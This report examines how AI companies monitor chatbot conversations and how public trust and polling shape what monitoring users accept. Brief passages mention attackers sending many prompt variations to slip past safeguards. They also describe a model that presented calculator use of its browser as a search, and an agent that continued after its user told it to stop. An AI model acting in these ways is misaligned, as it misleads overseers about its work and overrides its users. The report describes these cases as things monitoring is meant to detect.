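# How public trust limits the ways AI companies can monitor their users

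## What AI companies monitor, and what trust and legitimacy mean

OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) all use software to scan conversations on their consumer services, let staff or contractors read some of them, and keep records. They act against people who break their rules, and in rare cases a company reports a user to the police. Oversight here means what a company does to learn how people use its models and how the models behave in use, and what it does in response.

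The stated aims of monitoring, such as stopping fraud, cyberattacks and planned violence, are hard to object to, but the methods are more contentious because software that scans for a planned attack also scans medical worries, drafts of novels and arguments with a spouse. How much monitoring a company can introduce and keep depends partly on what users, customers, employees and lawmakers will accept.

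### The path of a message

When someone tells ChatGPT that they want to hurt a former colleague, software examines the message before any person does. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the company's tools, which include classifiers (models that score a conversation or image for signs of a given kind of misuse), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching. Hash-matching detects known images. It usually relies on a perceptual hash, a short code computed from an image. The code stays the same, or nearly so, when someone resizes or lightly edits the image. If the code of an uploaded image matches one on a list of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the system flags it. Companies train classifiers to look for images that aren't on the list. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company sent 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026 to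 NCMEC, the US clearing house for such material; 12,614 came from hash-matching and 2,018 from a classifier for unlisted images.

Threats in text are harder to detect because much of the evidence lies outside any single message. OpenAI notes that a message may look harmless alone but worrying as part of a long conversation, or of several. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a more technical case, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the model's safeguards. No single variation reveals much, so a system that discards each request after checking it will miss the pattern. Retention, meaning how long a company keeps conversations and their flags, therefore affects detection as well as privacy.

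If the message about the colleague is flagged, trained reviewers at OpenAI read it with the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a breach of policy, or escalate the case for closer review. OpenAI uses people here because automated systems may pick up a signal without capturing intent, for example when the message might be a line from a thriller.

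Companies differ in what else their reviewers read. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that reviewers, including contractors, see a subset of chats to improve the product as well as to enforce the rules. Google detaches chats from the user's account before sending them to contractors, and it advises users not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Anthropic is stricter with the business data it stores from its most capable models. By default, none of its staff can read this data. A small group of approved reviewers can get access only through a controlled process, for instance after a flag, and Anthropic logs every access.

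The penalties in OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) include warnings, limits on sharing content and loss of the account. For violence, OpenAI aims to ban the user immediately. It also closes their other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, compared with 1.45 million in the previous half-year, according to the January edition of its *System Trust and Reporting*. Those totals include bans for breaching the company's terms and for use from countries it doesn't serve, so they don't measure how many dangerous users it found. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, equal to a little over a tenth of the number of appeals. That fraction isn't an error rate for all bans, because there were fewer than four appeals for every hundred bans.

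A ban also depends on recognising the person behind the account. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says that from July 2026 the company may ask consumers to confirm their age or identity "to help keep our services safe and secure". The evidence can include a government identity document, or a photo or video of the person's face and measurements taken from it.

AI companies also keep records of conversations, sometimes after users delete them. When a user deletes a Claude conversation, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days, according to *How long do you store my data?*. If automated systems have flagged the chat as a breach of its usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months unless the user chooses otherwise, but it keeps chats that a reviewer has read for up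 to three years, even if the user deletes their activity. Google also keeps new chats for 72 hours when saving is turned off. So a flag or a review, which the user may never learn of, can affect how long a company keeps a conversation more than the user's decision to delete it.

Very few cases go further. OpenAI escalates a limited subset for deeper investigation using structured criteria, with mental health and behavioural experts advising on the difficult ones. It notifies the police when a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. It can do this without the user having discussed a target, a means and a time, so the person in the example could be reported without having described a full plan. Anthropic's privacy policy of July 2026 permits disclosure to the police on a "good-faith belief" that it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, among other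 grounds. This wording is new, but the earlier version already allowed disclosure to protect anyone's health and safety, according to a side-by-side copy at ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms.

A police referral of this kind is the company's own decision, while separate rules govern its response to legal demands. OpenAI (2026) requires a government that wants user data to provide valid legal process, unless the company believes in good faith that an emergency poses a danger of death or serious injury.

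### One set of records, two uses

Companies also read conversations to catch their models misbehaving. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used reasoning models to find past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and then to check whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave. In one, ChatGPT responded to an ambiguous request with a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows, and the fault was discovered only because the user complained about the lost data.

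Another finding involved a user who had asked for help rewriting increasingly intense pleas asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. If the user meant to deceive, Sheahan treats this as misuse by a human, which may lead to action against the account. A search for the model's faults can therefore also uncover misuse by users, and people who left a setting on to help improve the product may be penalized as a result.

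*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) is the largest published example of the second use. OpenAI took about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, removed identifying details, and replaced the old model's reply with one from a new model. OpenAI then counted undesirable replies to predict how often they would occur after release. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. The method would also have exposed, before release, a behavior OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", in which a model used its browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a search.

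This kind of research needs many conversations. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If a fault occurs at random once in ten million conversations, the chance of finding it at least once in a sample of *n* is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ, or about 12% for 1.3 million conversations and about 6% for 650,000. Every user who withholds permission shrinks the sample, and if cautious users talk to chatbots about different things, it also becomes less representative. Outsiders who rely on public data are at a further disadvantage. When OpenAI repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

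Limits on reading conversations therefore restrict the search for both misuse and faulty models, though not always equally. Both OpenAI projects used only conversations from users whose settings allowed it. Users have no such choice about monitoring for misuse. Google still uses chats for protection, with human reviewers, when saving is off, and Anthropic reserves the right to use flagged conversations for safety work and model improvement even if the user has opted out of training. A privacy setting on a consumer account therefore mostly limits what the company can learn about its model, while a business contract under which the company stores nothing limits both searches. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives examples of both kinds of risk that may show only across several interactions, including people who repeatedly probe the safeguards and an AI agent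 that carries on after its user has told it to stop.

### Where a company can look

Everything described so far happens on the company's servers. Chatbot messages are encrypted in transit, but the company's systems decrypt them on arrival because the model has to process the text to answer. The company can then technically read them, and its staff are restrained mostly by policy, backed by access controls and logs.

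Client-side scanning checks content on the user's own phone or computer before the device encrypts or uploads it. Apple announced such a system for photos in 2021 and later abandoned it, and European lawmakers have argued for years over whether to require scanning of private messages.

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message, so a messaging service such as Signal or WhatsApp cannot read the text it carries. The service may still know who wrote to whom, and a recipient can still report a message. By contrast, a company that can read messages on its server can only promise not to. Client-side scanning alarms people who rely on encryption because it inspects the content before it is encrypted, so the content can be checked even though the encryption is intact.

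End-to-end encryption is an awkward fit for chatbots because the company's model is itself the recipient. It protects a conversation from the company only if the model runs on a system the company can't see into. Some business contracts come close to this by leaving the storage or the encryption keys with the customer, so that automated checks run but the company's staff cannot read the text. Even under these contracts, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material (CSAM) for manual review and legally required reports.

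### Trust, legitimacy and justification

Trust here means a user's expectation that a company will handle what it sees competently and in the user's interest. A user can expect one without the other. For example, someone may believe that OpenAI means well but doubt that its reviewers can distinguish fiction from a real threat.

Legitimacy concerns the right to act at all. The usual starting point is the sociologist Mark Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), which defines it as a generalized perception that an organisation's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate within a socially constructed system of norms, values and beliefs. Suchman distinguishes three kinds. Pragmatic legitimacy depends on how the audience benefits, as when a bank welcomes monitoring that catches stolen passwords. Moral legitimacy depends on a judgement that the activity is right, whoever benefits. Cognitive legitimacy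 comes from people taking a practice for granted, as most now do with spam filters. Suchman also observes that an organisation can depart a long way from society's norms and stay legitimate because nobody notices, which is relevant to monitoring because users never see much of it.

A narrower sense of legitimacy is more useful for discussing the power to read, ban and report. In this sense, legitimacy is the belief that a company or authority has the right to use a power, held even by people who dislike a particular result. A banned user who thinks the ban was a mistake, but accepts that Anthropic may ban people and files an appeal, sees that power as legitimate. Someone can also trust Anthropic without seeing its power as legitimate, for example if they are sure it would handle a referral carefully but think no private company should be deciding such things.

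People can also refuse a practice without taking either view. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require business customers to accept 30 days of data storage if they wanted its most capable models, even if they had used earlier models with no storage. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft was among the companies that restricted internal use. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that these customers generally saw the value of retention, but that many in regulated industries could not easily accept it because rules govern who may see privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports. Anthropic has an interest in giving this explanation, but the remedy it chose is consistent with it. The automated monitoring stays, while customers can keep the data and do the human review themselves.

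Whether people accept a practice is a separate question from whether it is justified. Acceptance concerns people's attitudes and behaviour, which can be measured through surveys, protests and cancelled subscriptions. Justification depends on how much harm the practice prevents, how many innocent people it catches, whether a less intrusive method would work as well, and what rights it infringes. A majority may support a scanner that hardly works, tolerate one only because they have never heard of it, or reject one that would save lives. Acceptance has some bearing on justification, since informed consent is a reason in a practice's favour, but it doesn't settle whether the practice is justified. A company that wants to keep using a method needs people to accept it, even if the company has good reasons for using it.

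Public perceptions limit a monitoring method in four ways. Users hold back what they type, or switch to a service that monitors them less. Experts and the company's own staff object publicly, giving other people reasons to worry about a system they could not have assessed alone. Business customers demand exemptions and have had some success. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still set 30 days' storage as the default but offered eligible customers a temporary exemption. Legislators and courts intervene, and their rules also bind companies whose users never complained.

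## How private people think their chatbot conversations are

People can object to a company reading their conversations even though they sent it the text themselves. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity explains why this isn't a contradiction. It holds that a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting in which someone gave the information. For example, if a patient tells a doctor about a drinking problem, the doctor would still wrong the patient by telling an employer.

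A full description of an information flow has five parts: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the terms of transfer, which the theory calls the transmission principle. Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT whether her brother's new medication could be making him violent. She is the sender, OpenAI's system is the recipient, her brother is the subject, and the information is medical. As she understands the terms, the system will use her words to answer her. If a classifier flags the conversation and a reviewer opens it, the same text reaches a new recipient, and the terms now include a search for signs of danger.

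Whether this breaches her privacy depends on the norms for talking to a chatbot, which are still unsettled. If a chatbot is like a search engine, she should probably expect some logging, but if it is more like a doctor, she can expect confidentiality with a narrow exception for emergencies. Her brother did not agree to the conversation or to any monitoring of it.

### An experiment with 300 ChatGPT users

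To find out which parts of a flow matter to users, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, recruited 300 US adults who used ChatGPT at least monthly. Each participant read 30 short scenarios, or vignettes, in which the participant's own ChatGPT conversations had gone to some organisation. The wording varied at random in seven places:

- the recipient (seven options, including a hospital, an insurance company, a government agency and a big tech company)
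- the recipient's location (the United States, the European Union or China)
- the purpose (eight options, including advertising, training AI models and fighting terrorism)
- the conversations involved (all of them, or only those about work, relationships, health, or legal and ethical questions)
- whether the participant had received a request for consent, had only received notice of the collection, or had heard nothing
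- whether the conversations were anonymous
- whether software had removed personally identifying details

These options allow 10,080 different vignettes. For each one they saw, participants rated two statements from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. One said that the use was appropriate, and the other that it would concern them. The researchers then estimated how much each change in wording moved the ratings, adjusting for some people's tendency to give higher ratings than others. Because the wording varied at random, they could attribute differences in the ratings to the wording rather than to who read it.

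The table shows the main effects in points, compared with a baseline in which a US hospital receives anonymous conversations with consent, to improve users' experience with AI.

| Change to the vignette | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| User hears nothing about the collection | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| User receives notice but no request for consent | −0.4* | +0.2* |
| Identifying details stay in | −2.0 | +2.3 |
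| Conversations are not anonymous | −1.4 | +1.1* |
| Recipient is a big tech company | +1.3* | +0.2* |
| Recipient is a government agency | −0.2* | +0.7* |
| Purpose is personalised advertising | −0.7* | +0.1* |
| Purpose is fighting terrorism | −1.4* | +0.5* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

All the effects are small. The model predicts an appropriateness rating of 41 for the starting point, which is below neutral, and about 34 if the user is told nothing and both safeguards are missing. So the safeguards made participants somewhat less unhappy with a practice they disliked in every version. The effect of consent was no larger among participants with stronger privacy concerns.

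Tran and colleagues found that ratings were about the same whether the user was only notified or was asked for permission, and fell only when the user was told nothing. They emphasise informed consent, but their estimates support the narrower conclusion that notice matters. If this also holds for monitoring, a company loses more by not disclosing a practice than by not offering a choice about it.

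It is harder to believe that the recipient made no difference, because that would mean people don't mind whether their conversations go to a hospital or an insurer. The margins of error are about two points either way, so the experiment rules out large differences between recipients, but it could have missed differences as big as the effect of removing identifying details. Participants also had to keep track of seven changing details across 30 nearly identical paragraphs, and some may have stopped noticing the recipient.

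Other answers from the same people suggest that where the information goes does matter. On average, they were willing to let a chatbot use their chat history to personalise its answers (a score of 63 out of 100). They were unwilling to let the same history be used to improve content moderation on their social media (33), or to give a chatbot access to their email (17). This roughly fits the theory of contextual integrity, which predicts that people will be fairly relaxed about information that stays in the setting where they shared it, but will resist its being moved to another.

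None of the vignettes described OpenAI's own staff reading a flagged conversation, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about monitoring. The sample was also younger, more male and more Democratic than the US population, and more than half had at least a bachelor's degree.

When participants were asked to classify 14 kinds of information, 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and most of that group chose "sensitive". Chats ranked as more sensitive than emails and social media posts, close to browsing history, and less sensitive than phone calls and text messages. Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% their finances, 27% their mental health and 13% legal questions.

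### Trust in the companies

Larger surveys find similar unease, although most of their questions are about AI in general. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February 2026 and weighted to represent the country. When Pew asked whether the increased use of AI "will make your personal information" more or less secure, 71% chose less secure and 3% more secure. When asked how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", 59% answered "not too much" or "none", and 8% answered "quite a bit" or "a great deal".

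*Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (ABC News, 2026) reports a similar result from a CNN poll, in which 69% of Americans had little or no trust in AI developers to act in their users' best interests. This is closer to the kind of trust that matters for monitoring, because it is about whose interests the company serves. But some of the distrust may be directed at the technology industry as a whole. In June 2026, Gallup (2026) found that 20% of Americans had high confidence in large technology companies, compared with 28% for the medical system and 45% for the police.

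Lavigne, Hayes and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,454 people in Canada in late 2025 for *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots*. Of those surveyed, 79% were somewhat or very concerned about privacy and data collection. But the questions were about young people's use of chatbots, and adults may worry more about a teenager's conversations than about their own. About 80% supported limits on data collection, but roughly three-quarters or more also supported age verification, which can require users to hand over more data.

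*AI Trust Report 2026*, by the commercial polling company Morning Consult, finds distrust of AI brands almost entirely in rich English-speaking countries. Across the markets it tracks in Africa, South America and Asia, the share of people who trust these brands exceeds the share who distrust them by an average of about 50 percentage points. A backlash in the United States or Britain is therefore weak evidence of how users in Brazil or India would react to the same practice.

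### Who users think can read their chats

Many users suspect that their conversations aren't private but don't know who might see them. Participants in the ChatGPT experiment leaned towards disagreeing that their chats would stay private, averaging 40 out of 100 for agreement. Their answers varied widely, so a fair number did expect privacy.

Many regular chatbot users don't know how companies use their data. In mid-2024, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) screened a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults and surveyed 906 who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these users, 54% didn't know whether companies could use their data to improve models, and another 10% believed that companies did not. Only 14% knew that they could opt out. Awareness may have grown since the survey, which is more than two years old.

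DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026) provides more recent evidence, but the company benefits when people worry about ordinary chatbots. It sells privacy products and runs Duck.ai, a chatbot service that competes with larger companies by promising anonymity. DuckDuckGo surveyed 1,944 US adults in June 2026 through an online panel, with quotas for age, gender and region, but did not weight the results. Only 25% said they knew that courts and police can subpoena chats. The survey also listed six facts about how companies store, review and disclose conversations, including that employees can read them, and 43% of respondents said they knew none of the six, as did a third of those who described themselves as active users. True awareness could be lower, because people may claim to have known a fact once they have read it.

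In the same survey, 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something that they withheld from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. That could include someone who discussed a pay dispute with ChatGPT and their spouse, but not with a colleague. The figure is evidence that people confide in chatbots, but not that a third of users tell them things no one else knows.

These gaps matter because the practices users know least about are the ones that make up monitoring. Under the policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, people may read a flagged conversation even if the user has turned off the training setting. A user who has turned it off has some reason to believe that nobody will read their chats.

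### Confiding in a program

People disclose more when a chatbot seems to understand them, even if they don't believe it has feelings. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), Cao, Laabadli and colleagues interviewed 21 US users in the summer of 2025. The interviewees described empathy as understanding someone, sharing their emotions, caring about them, expressing support, and helping. Almost all regarded a chatbot's empathy as a simulation, and most thought it could not share emotions or care. Almost all still said they disclosed more when a chatbot seemed empathic.

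Some interviewees seem to have opened up because the chatbot identified feelings they hadn't mentioned. One had talked at length about grief for a dead father, and valued the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Others found it easier to talk because there was nobody to be embarrassed in front of. Their ease depends on believing that no person is reading, so users who learn about human review could stop feeling able to talk openly.

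A few interviewees went further and assumed that the makers of an empathic chatbot would protect their information better. One expected this from Flourish, a chatbot they used for emotional support, but thought that someone might read their ChatGPT conversations. A chatbot's tone does not necessarily reflect how its maker handles data, so a warm manner can lead users to expect protections that the company never promised. But when a chatbot failed at a task and offered sympathy instead of a fix, some people felt manipulated and became less open.

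Cao and colleagues recruited only people who had already perceived empathy in a chatbot, and relied on their own accounts of what they had disclosed, so the study can't show how large the effect is or how many users it touches. It does describe how people can know that they are talking to a company's software and still not think about the company while they type.

### The gap between concern and behaviour

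Chatbot use has grown even though many people distrust AI companies. Pew found that 59% lacked confidence in the companies in both 2024 and 2026, while the share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49%, although Pew changed the question about use slightly. KFF, a US health policy organisation, found in its *Health Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026) that 20% of adults turned to AI tools for health information at least weekly in May 2026, up from 13% two years earlier. Among chatbot users in the Pew survey, 42% had sought medical advice and 20% had sought emotional support or advice.

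Researchers often call this kind of mismatch the privacy paradox, though part of it is only apparent. In the ChatGPT experiment, 82% of participants rated chats as sensitive and 47% had discussed health, so at least 29% must have done both. People also consider what they tell a doctor sensitive, but they tell the doctor anyway because they want help. Telling a chatbot about an illness conflicts with a concern for privacy only if the person expects the information to reach someone it shouldn't.

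Studies of users also leave out the people who act most fully on their privacy worries by not using chatbots at all. Of the Americans who don't use chatbots, 54% (roughly 28% of all adults) told Pew that concern about "how my personal information will be used" was a major reason. Privacy is probably not decisive for all of them, since 60% of non-users also gave lack of interest as a major reason. But if the most worried people stay away, the remaining users will look careless by comparison. Even so, about half of the regular UK users said they either kept sensitive material out of their chats or always edited it.

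### What continued use shows

A company might argue that people accept its published policies by continuing to use its chatbot. The strength of that argument depends on why worried people keep using it.

People's preference for privacy may be real but weak. They may tell a pollster that they are concerned, because saying so takes no effort, and then choose the useful product. The benefits seem large enough to make this plausible, since nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful (Yam 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). Most of Cao's interviewees also did nothing to protect their privacy. But participants in the ChatGPT experiment were reluctant to share their email even for a subscription worth $200 a month, rating their willingness at 25 out of 100 on average. This offer was also hypothetical, so it can't show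 what people would do if it were real.

If weak privacy preferences fully explain why people keep using chatbots, their continued use is reasonable evidence that they accept the level of privacy they think they have. It isn't evidence that they would accept more intrusive monitoring. Someone who doesn't mind automated scanning may object to a stranger reading their messages or to the company calling the police.

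For particular practices, ignorance is a better-supported explanation. Most of the UK users didn't know their chats were used for training, so they couldn't have been weighing this against the benefits. Their continued use of chatbots doesn't show whether they accept the practice, and a company that treats it as consent risks a sudden backlash when a news story or lawsuit reveals the practice. In the experiment, not being told about the collection lowered approval more than any other change, which suggests the same risk. But many users disclose personal matters even though they already doubt that their chats are private, so ignorance can't explain everything, and more information might change fewer habits than privacy advocates hope.

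People may also keep using chatbots because they see no good alternative. Switching between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic doesn't help, since none of them lets consumers turn off monitoring for misuse. Among employed chatbot users, 63% use one at work, and some have no choice about it. Others may find a doctor or therapist too expensive or too embarrassing to talk to. Still, less monitored services exist and half of US adults don't use a chatbot at all, so people have a good deal of choice. This explanation is also the least tested of the three, because these surveys didn't ask whether people would switch to an equally good chatbot whose conversations nobody could read.

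When users feel stuck with a chatbot, their continued use is a sign of dependence and has little moral weight as consent. It is also a poor predictor of whether they will stay. A company could keep an unpopular form of monitoring for years without losing many customers, then lose many quickly once a rival offers the same quality with less intrusion.

All three explanations could be true of one person, who might care only mildly about training, know nothing about human review and have no affordable therapist. An AI company could distinguish between them with an experiment. It would tell a random group of users plainly, at the start of a chat, that staff may read flagged conversations, and offer some of that group an equally capable model without human review. If the notice alone changed what people typed, ignorance was part of the reason. If people changed their behaviour only when they were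 also offered the other model, the lack of alternatives mattered more. If neither made any difference, the company would have much better grounds for saying that its users don't mind.

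## When people support scanning and reporting

People who consider their chats sensitive may still want software to search those chats for evidence of a serious crime. In European polls on scanning private messages, support ranges from 18% to almost 90%, depending on the pollster and the subject. These polls concern photos, emails and messaging apps, so they apply to chatbots only by analogy. A Canadian survey from March 2026 dealt directly with AI companies reporting their users.

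### A German survey of five purposes

*Attitudes towards Client-Side Scanning for CSAM, Terrorism, Drug Trafficking, Drug Use* (Geierhaas, Otto and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,062 German adults from an online panel, who roughly matched the population in age, gender and region. They first read about software that searches phones and laptops for crime-related files and informs the police if it finds something suspicious. They then rated six scenarios in which the manufacturer's software automatically searched their own data.

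The study's design drew on contextual integrity, so the scenarios differed in how information flowed. The software searched either images or text messages, either on the participant's device or in cloud storage, and either the police or a company such as Apple or Google investigated any suspicion. Participants rated the software in each scenario for five purposes, on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

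| Purpose of the scanning | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Child abuse | 65% |
| Terrorism | 61% |
| Drug trafficking | 51% |
| Tax evasion | 38% |
| Drug use | 33% |

Approval is half as high at the bottom of the table as at the top, although the software, the data and the investigators are the same. This suggests how much function creep could reduce support. A clear majority would support a scanner introduced to fight child abuse, but its operator would lose that majority by extending it to drug use. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because participants rated all five purposes side by side and may have felt prompted to distinguish between them.

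Where the scanning took place hardly affected people's approval. The odds of a more approving answer were only 1.06 times as high for scanning on the device as for scanning in the cloud, even though security specialists regard scanning on people's own devices as a serious new intrusion. Geierhaas and colleagues note that their short descriptions left out some practical differences, such as users being able to avoid a cloud scan by turning off cloud storage.

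Who investigated mattered more. The odds of approval were 1.87 times as high when the police investigated as when a company did. This is awkward for AI companies because their own staff review flagged conversations before anyone contacts the police. Parents were no more likely than other people to approve of scanning for child abuse.

Trust had a modest effect. Participants who trusted companies like Google and Apple to obey the law were more likely to approve of scenarios in which a company investigated, but the correlation was only 0.26, so trust accounts for about 7% of the variation in approval. The correlation between trust in the government and approval of police investigations was 0.16, or about 2% of the variation. A company therefore has little reason to expect that a better reputation alone would make people accept scanning for a purpose they dislike.

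Many people who supported scanning also worried about misuse. Four-fifths of the participants approved of scanning for at least one purpose in at least one scenario. Of these, about 55% were concerned about misuse, 27% were undecided and 18% were not concerned. The concerned supporters made up about 44% of the whole sample. Geierhaas and colleagues suggest that these people may have knowingly accepted a risk in order to protect others. If so, they could withdraw their support once misuse actually occurred.

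### Polls from both sides of the European debate

Support is higher in the European Commission's *Protection of children against online sexual abuse* (2023), or Flash Eurobarometer 532, part of the EU's official series of opinion polls. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 26,270 adults online across all 27 member states in summer 2023 for the Commission's home affairs department. The Commission had already proposed a law that would require some services to detect CSAM.

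Of these respondents, 87% supported detecting CSAM and grooming (approaching children online to abuse them) in messages such as email and chat, and 83% supported it in end-to-end encrypted messages. Support also varied little by technique. It was 89% for tools that find images already known to the police, 85% for AI that looks for new images, and 84% for AI that looks for grooming.

The questionnaire emphasised the benefits of detection. Respondents first read that the police use companies' reports to "stop ongoing abuse, rescue children and bring perpetrators to justice". They then considered how common abuse was, and whether exchanges of abuse material "should be left undetected". Before giving their view of the proposed law, which 78% supported, they read that detection would become illegal if the EU failed to agree on new legislation. They also read that the tools "may interfere to a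 different extent with the privacy of the users", but the questionnaire did not mention mistakes.

The answer options also differed from those in the German survey. Ipsos let people choose between two degrees of support and two of opposition, or decline to answer, but offered no neutral midpoint. This may help explain why 78% of the Germans in the Eurobarometer sample supported scanning encrypted messages, while approval of scanning for child abuse in the German survey averaged 65%.

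Patrick Breyer's *Poll* reports the opposite result. About 72% of respondents opposed automatically searching all of every citizen's personal emails and messages for suspected child pornography, and 18% were in favour. Breyer, then a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament and a leading opponent of the scanning plans, commissioned YouGov to question 10,265 people in ten EU countries. The press release paraphrases the question they were asked.

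Child protection groups have commissioned polls too. *Strong public support for EU child sexual abuse legislation* (2026) presents a poll for the Internet Watch Foundation, a British-based hotline that works to remove abuse images. The polling company Savanta surveyed 6,004 adults in Germany, Italy and Poland in November 2025, and 85% supported the proposed EU law. Savanta's earlier *Online Child Safety Poll* (2023) covered 25,151 adults in the UK and 15 EU countries. It was conducted for ECPAT, an international network against the sexual exploitation of children, and the British charity NSPCC. In its headline, ECPAT said that 95% of Europeans polled wanted laws to protect children from sexual abuse online. That figure measures support for a goal, which people can share while opposing the scanning of private messages.

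| Poll | What respondents judged | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Geierhaas and colleagues | Manufacturer's software searching "your" images or texts for child abuse | 65% |
| European Commission | Detecting CSAM and grooming in messages, where a platform poses a significant risk | 87% |
| European Commission | The same, in end-to-end encrypted messages | 83% |
| IWF | A law under which companies could have to detect and remove abuse images | 85% |
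| Patrick Breyer | Automatic searches of everyone's emails and messages for suspected material | 18% |

### How the wording changes the answer

The Commission's question and Breyer's could describe the same software, since a scanner has to examine innocent messages to find criminal ones. Respondents asked about "detecting child sexual abuse material" may picture only the criminal's messages, while those asked about searching everybody's mail will think of their own.

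Breyer makes this objection in *Manipulative EU opinion poll no justification for indiscriminate chat control*, arguing that the Commission's wording implies a system that never flags innocent messages. The page also quotes Martin Höpner of the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Societies, who complains that the Commission asked only "sunshine questions", whose answers were bound to favour its plans. Breyer's own question is also slanted, because it mentions every citizen's messages but omits the condition that a platform must pose a significant risk. Breyer argues, though, that in practice the law could reach any service.

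The two polls differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which words led to the different results. Some of the surveys changed only one element at a time, so they provide better evidence about the three subjects most likely to sway people.

In the German survey, naming child abuse as the purpose of scanning raised approval by 32 percentage points compared with naming drug use. People can reasonably accept an intrusion for one purpose and refuse it for another, so this is more than an effect of wording. Reminding people of the benefits seems to do much less. Geierhaas and colleagues told a random third of participants that scanning software could solve or prevent crimes like child abuse and terrorism. This group approved of scanning in 50% of its answers, compared with 51% in a group that read only a neutral description.

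Mentioning encryption lowers support only slightly. In the Eurobarometer, support fell by four points. In the 2023 poll published by ECPAT (2023), 76% of UK respondents supported a requirement to detect abuse on direct messaging platforms, and 73% supported one on end-to-end encrypted platforms.

People also value encryption when asked about it separately. *Encryption and concerns about access to private online communication* (2026), by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), reports that 77% consider it very or fairly important for protecting their private communication online. If that figure and the Eurobarometer's 83% both held for the same population, at least 60% of people would value encryption and also support detecting abuse in encrypted messages. They may see no conflict between the two. Eurobarometer respondents were told that encryption stops outsiders from viewing a message,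 but not that a provider would have to check the message on the user's device or find some other way around the encryption.

The evidence is mixed on whether the risk of false accusations reduces support for scanning. Another third of the German participants read that critics call such software mass surveillance, that others could expand and abuse it, and that errors could expose innocent people to interrogations and blocked accounts. They approved in 48% of their answers, and the difference from the other groups could easily be due to chance. An earlier run of the survey, with 1,014 people and milder texts, also found no effect.

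Geierhaas and colleagues suggest that trust in the German state may have weakened the warning's effect, but trust and approval were only weakly correlated, so this is unlikely to be the main reason. The warning also didn't say how often the errors happen. According to Breyer, respondents in the YouGov poll did learn of a "high risk of false positives" before they answered. A pollster could test whether the error rate matters by telling randomly assigned groups different rates for the same scanner, but none of these pollsters reports doing so.

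Campaigners and journalists can supply such information in whatever form they like. Euronews' *Should the EU scan your private messages with Chat Control?* (July 2026) told readers that critics expected unreliable filters to flag ordinary family photos, then invited them to vote. Readers chose whether to take part, so the vote can't measure public opinion, but many people will first hear about a scanner in similar terms.

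### Age and country

Younger people are less willing to put detection ahead of privacy. In the Eurobarometer, 45% of those aged 18 to 24 said the ability to detect child abuse was more important than the right to online privacy, compared with 66% of those over 54. Most of the other young respondents called the two equally important. Only 2% of the whole sample said privacy was more important.

Rughiniş, Vulpe and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these data in *Balancing act*. Age still predicted the answer after they controlled for how widespread respondents thought abuse was, how dangerous respondents thought the internet was for children, and how experienced respondents were with the internet. So the age difference isn't simply because older people think abuse is more common or have less experience with the internet.

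Respondents in Central and Eastern Europe gave privacy more weight than those elsewhere. Life expectancy was the strongest country-level predictor, and concern for privacy was lower in countries where people live longer. Rughiniş and colleagues interpret this as a sign of deep institutional differences between countries. But with only 27 countries, many other differences between east and west could produce the same pattern. The German survey, which included a test for a similar legacy of state surveillance in the former East Germany, found no reliable difference in approval between east and west.

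### Different systems under one name

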